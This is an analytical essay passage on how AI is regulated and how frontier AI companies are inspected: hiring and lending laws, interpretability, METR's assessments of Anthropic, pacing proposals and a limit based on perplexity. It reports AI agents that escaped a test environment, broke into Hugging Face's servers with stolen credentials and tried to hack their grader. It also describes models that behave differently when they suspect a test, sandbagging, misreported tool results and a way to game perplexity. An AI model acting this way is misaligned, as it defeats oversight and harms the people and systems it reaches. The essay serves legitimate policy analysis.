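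New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

The federal government has asked for access to models instead of publication. Under the voluntary framework in the June 2026 executive order, it can examine leading models up to 30 days before release. This could reveal more than a company's public report, because government testers can try the model themselves. But the details are still secret, so outsiders don't know what the testers measure or what result would worry them. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's two models also suggests that participation is less voluntary than it sounds.

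Thirty days may be enough to test for known dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, but it is probably too short to find an unknown fault, judging by the auditors' poor results in the sandbagging experiment. Universities and start-ups also have little idea which methods to develop if a framework has no published tests. The EU's request for standards at least showed them what regulators needed.

### Too permissive or too demanding

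Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, objects to risk regulation, the approach behind most of these laws, which accepts some risk in exchange for a technology's benefits and tries to reduce the harm. Kaminski argues that lawmakers who choose it have already assumed that people will use the technology and that its problems can be fixed. They may never ask whether an employer should let software judge applicants' personalities at all. Kaminski adds that it deals badly with harms to dignity or autonomy, which are hard to measure.

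Under Local Law 144, for example, an employer can comply while using a tool that rates every applicant's facial expressions, provided the auditor calculates the ratios. Because the ratios compare groups, a tool that demeaned all groups equally would get a perfect score. The objection applies less to the AI Act, which bans emotion recognition at work and several other practices outright. Kaminski also acknowledges that risk regulation can be strict, as when a licensing authority refuses to approve a product, and that it suits AI harms in some ways because they are often widespread and hard to trace to a single cause. Kaminski proposes adding stronger precautions and liability.

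Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues instead that the EU overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems. Raposo considers the 2026 amendments mostly cosmetic and says they only gave the EU more time.

Raposo is right that a delay does not make the requirements easier to meet. The missed deadlines also show that the EU wrote duties before anyone could say exactly how to fulfil them. Nobody knows yet whether the duties are too strict, because no company has had to comply with them and their costs and benefits have not been measured. New York's experience suggests a different danger, that a light requirement with vague limits has little effect, even though it costs little to meet.

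Each objection can be correct about different systems. A small company that sells exam-scoring software may face more paperwork than the risk justifies, and a system that nobody should use may pass every test.

### Whether the harm fell

Counts of audits, notices and incident reports measure companies' paperwork. Local Law 144 was meant to reduce discrimination in hiring, but Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from the published information whether it has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. The published averages would improve whether employers stopped using biased tools or kept using them and hid the audits, because those audits would disappear from the public record in both cases.

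Even a complete set of audits would not cover the hiring methods that replace abandoned tools. An employer that abandons software with an impact ratio of 0.75 may go back to human recruiters whose ratio is 0.7, and no law requires an audit of recruiters.

Researchers could measure discrimination directly by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In the largest American study of this kind, which covered 83,000 applications to big companies, employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names about 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names. If a law halved this gap, researchers would need roughly 100,000 applications before it took effect and another 100,000 afterwards to detect the change, assuming employers contact about a quarter of applicants. They would need even more to compare New York with other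 cities and rule out a national trend as the cause.

Lending is easier to study, because lenders already hold records of whom they refused and who repaid. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules gives European authorities about a year to collect these records, broken down by group, before lenders have to comply. New York City did not require employers to report any results before Local Law 144 took effect, so researchers there have no comparable baseline.

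## Inspection and disclosure inside frontier AI companies

New York's hiring law and the EU's high-risk rules at least specify what must be checked. Far fewer such requirements apply to frontier models. The companies that sell these models largely decide who examines them, what the examiners may publish and what happens afterwards.

A company understands a model to the extent that its own researchers know why the model behaves as it does. Disclosure means telling outsiders what the company knows. A company is accountable if somebody else can make it act on a finding. Even excellent interpretability research provides neither disclosure nor accountability, but step 3 of the substitution argument requires disclosure whenever the person who could act works outside the company, and step 4 requires accountability whenever acting would cost the company money.

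### A race with two finishing dates

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, from April 2025, Amodei describes interpretability as an attempt to build an MRI scanner for AI. The scan would have a high probability of finding many kinds of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He bet strongly that this would work within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

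Amodei also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and called it basically unacceptable to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. While the research continued, he therefore wanted governments to make companies publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and outsiders could see which of them behaved more responsibly. He also wanted governments to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. He hoped this would give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to get interpretability ready.

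If the scanner took the full five years, it would arrive in 2030, three years after the later date for powerful AI, and even using all of a two-year lead would not close the gap. The plan therefore depended on the research going faster. By December 2026, the research had not advanced far enough for a regulator to rely on it. The best tools in the AuditBench experiments found 58% of planted faults and did not look inside the model, and Anthropic's interpretability team had turned to narrower aims.

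### What a look inside changed before a release

Companies publish a report called a system card with each major model. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains one of the first detailed accounts of researchers inspecting a model's internals as part of a pre-release safety assessment.

In about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor, the model wrote that it might be in a test, so the researchers worried that its good behaviour might be partly a response to being watched. They found internal patterns associated with this suspicion and suppressed them, and the model then misbehaved more often. In the test described earlier, the rate rose from 0% to 8%.

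Anthropic released the model anyway, on 29 September 2025, and called it the best-aligned model it had produced. That may well have been correct, since a model can behave better than its predecessors and still behave worse than its test scores indicate. The inspection changed how much weight the scores deserved, but it did not change the decision to release. Anthropic had not published a rate of misbehaviour at which it would hold a model back, so outsiders could not tell what result would have stopped the release.

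Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its researchers used several interpretability methods to study specific odd behaviors, such as the model reporting a different answer from the one a software tool had returned. Anthropic again went ahead with the release. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the company's separate report on the risk that this model would commit sabotage, and thought it generally presented its evidence clearly. But METR published that review in March, when customers were already using the model.

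An earlier outside review had some effect on what Anthropic wrote. METR (2025) examined its pilot report on the sabotage risk from two older models, followed up on the arguments in the drafts, and obtained further private evidence. Both the report and the review went through several revisions.

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Testers can measure this skill by giving the model software to attack. In these cases, ordinary tests of a dangerous ability led to the stricter decision, while inspecting a model's internals mainly helped the company interpret its tests.

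### Why research alone no longer seemed enough

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies also had to slow down. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. The agents had also tried to hack the system grading them. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July.

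The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a group of agents with similar aims and greater abilities could take over a large share of the computers on the internet. He added that less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause, because he thought researchers in 2023 would have had little to do with the time. He compared studying the alignment of 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The same reasoning appears in Gan's scenario, where a pause is worth far more if the company uses it for safety research.

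The essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and assess both how it trains models and the finished products.

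### From light rules to a power to block

Amodei asked legislators for considerably more in 2026 than in 2025. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for a law. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, quotes the details of most of them.

| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
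| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and public reports of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Compulsory tests by government agencies or testers they license |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access for outsiders who check that safeguards work as described |
| A speed limit | A wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable model may help improve future ones |
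| Pacing | Slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up |

The government could also block both the sale of a model and its use inside the company if the risk to the public were unacceptable. In 2025 Amodei thought it was too early to mandate inspections of models' internals, because nobody knew what a law should require. The new principles would make companies submit to tests and outside scrutiny while the models remain mostly opaque, so they do not depend on interpretability having succeeded.

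*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei as saying that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. So a leading advocate of interpretability research now asks for more regulation than he did before, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the research reduces the need for regulation. He could still be right to expect lighter rules once the scanner works.

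Lifland supports the first three principles, but doubts that anyone can decide which models to block without making disputed judgements, because the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped. He would still rather leave these judgements to a government than trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

### Six weeks without pretraining

Anthropic has taken some steps that no law required. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of the November essay that dates the delay from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI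 guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary and has also paused model launches.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this figure is a slight underestimate.

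As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects the wait to matter more if the company keeps it up. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the requirement starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

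The two-to-three-day figure measures only lost speed. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make theft harder or fix a flaw in how it trains the model, the delay could reduce risk without postponing any capability much. Nobody outside the company can yet check whether it has done so. More fundamentally, Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, and therefore an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate, whereas Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

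### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside look at a frontier company so far. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from AI doing the research.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on tests, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

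METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

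Readers cannot properly check these conclusions because Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything that was not already public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to state which of them depended on missing evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing parts include the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, which a government would need to judge how much time it has.

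Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If the evidence describes methods that speed up research, publishing it could help rivals move faster, which pacing is meant to prevent. The redactions also serve Anthropic's commercial interest by protecting its lead. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and other experts might well have read it differently.

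A British House of Commons committee asked for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, calling this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that Anthropic's reason for not publishing the report did not justify withholding it from a committee that could read it in private. Anthropic was able to decide for itself what to disclose, whereas European credit agencies that claim trade secrecy have to leave that decision to a court or data protection authority.

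### The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2"

METR's access also made it possible to compare what Anthropic knew with what it told the public. In August 2026 the company reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a factor above two described as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

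The public sentence was not false, but "about two, and possibly more" would have worried readers more. The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

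METR (2026) had already objected in May that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a survey with too small a sample. Anthropic then gave METR far more data for the next assessment.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The announcement came in an amended securities filing before the company's stock-market listing. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, an option that ordinary readers of a risk report do not have. It is unclear how much METR's review and securities law each influenced the announcement.

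### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" but did not specify what the information was (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026).

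*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both OpenAI's account and the researchers' own, which they gave in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

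OpenAI responded that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. Both accounts could be partly true. A company that handles dangerous technology needs rules about sensitive information, and an employee could break such a rule while trying to inform an evaluator. Without knowing what the three employees shared, outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were reasonable.

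The three researchers fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whoever was right, employees who are unsure what they may tell METR now have a reason to say less. California's protection for employees who report serious dangers covers reports to public authorities and within the company, but not reports to METR.

Outside inspection at OpenAI continued. METR's *Updates* list a three-week test, published on 22 October, of the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses, including that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company now monitors all of these runs for its most capable models, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). OpenAI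 acted on the finding without a court order. But monitoring costs a company far less than abandoning a model, so this is weak evidence of how a company would respond to a finding that threatened its main product.

### Scores for openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores 13 developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power, testing and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

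The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies that tend to disclose little, so the averages may overstate how much more secretive developers have become. The index also measures only whether a company publishes information. A developer could score highly by describing a dangerous model in detail, so IBM's score of 95 does not mean its models are the safest.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and two other large members of an industry body for frontier developers ranked in the middle of the index. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one. In 2025, Amodei hoped that disclosure would lead companies to compete on responsibility. He still thinks this works, and describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. The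 index suggests that this pressure is too weak to make the largest companies lead on openness.

### A limit based on perplexity

Companies could make commitments easier to check by agreeing on a numerical metric. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that the suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

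To calculate it, testers give the model a passage and record the probability it assigns to each word that actually comes next. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a language model gives every correct word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. This measure is attractive because testers can calculate it without understanding how the model works.

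Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

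A company could game a limit based on perplexity by taking a tenth of the probability from every word its model would normally consider and spreading it over words that never occur. If the model gave each correct word a probability of 0.125, that would fall to 0.1125, and perplexity would rise from 8 to about 8.9. The model would still rank the sensible words in the same order and be just as capable. An inspector with access to the model could detect this particular trick, but someone who received only the perplexity figure could not. So even a limit that requires no understanding of the model needs someone independent to measure perplexity.

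### Inspectors whom the company can send away

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises the plan for embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf points out that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it, under threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who earn much less will eventually apply for one, and evaluators who earn as much may depend on funders with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

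Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that commercial ambition comes first, since Anthropic did not delay its plans to go public. The company listed its shares in November.

METR took no payment from Anthropic and publicly disagreed with the company in both May and November, which answers part of this criticism. Karpf's stronger point, which he takes from the writer SE Gyges, is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The redactions are consistent with that, since METR could say publicly that important evidence was missing but could not publish the evidence or give it to Parliament.

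The Enron comparison is also evidence against relying only on legal requirements. American law already required companies like Enron to have independent audits, but Enron paid its auditor, which also sold it consulting services. In 2002 Congress created a public body to inspect auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit.

Karpf was writing about the September essay. In November, Amodei asked for a law that would require embedded evaluators, license outside testers and let the government block a model. The evaluators' independence under such a law would depend on who chose and paid them, and on whether they could report findings to the government without the company's permission.
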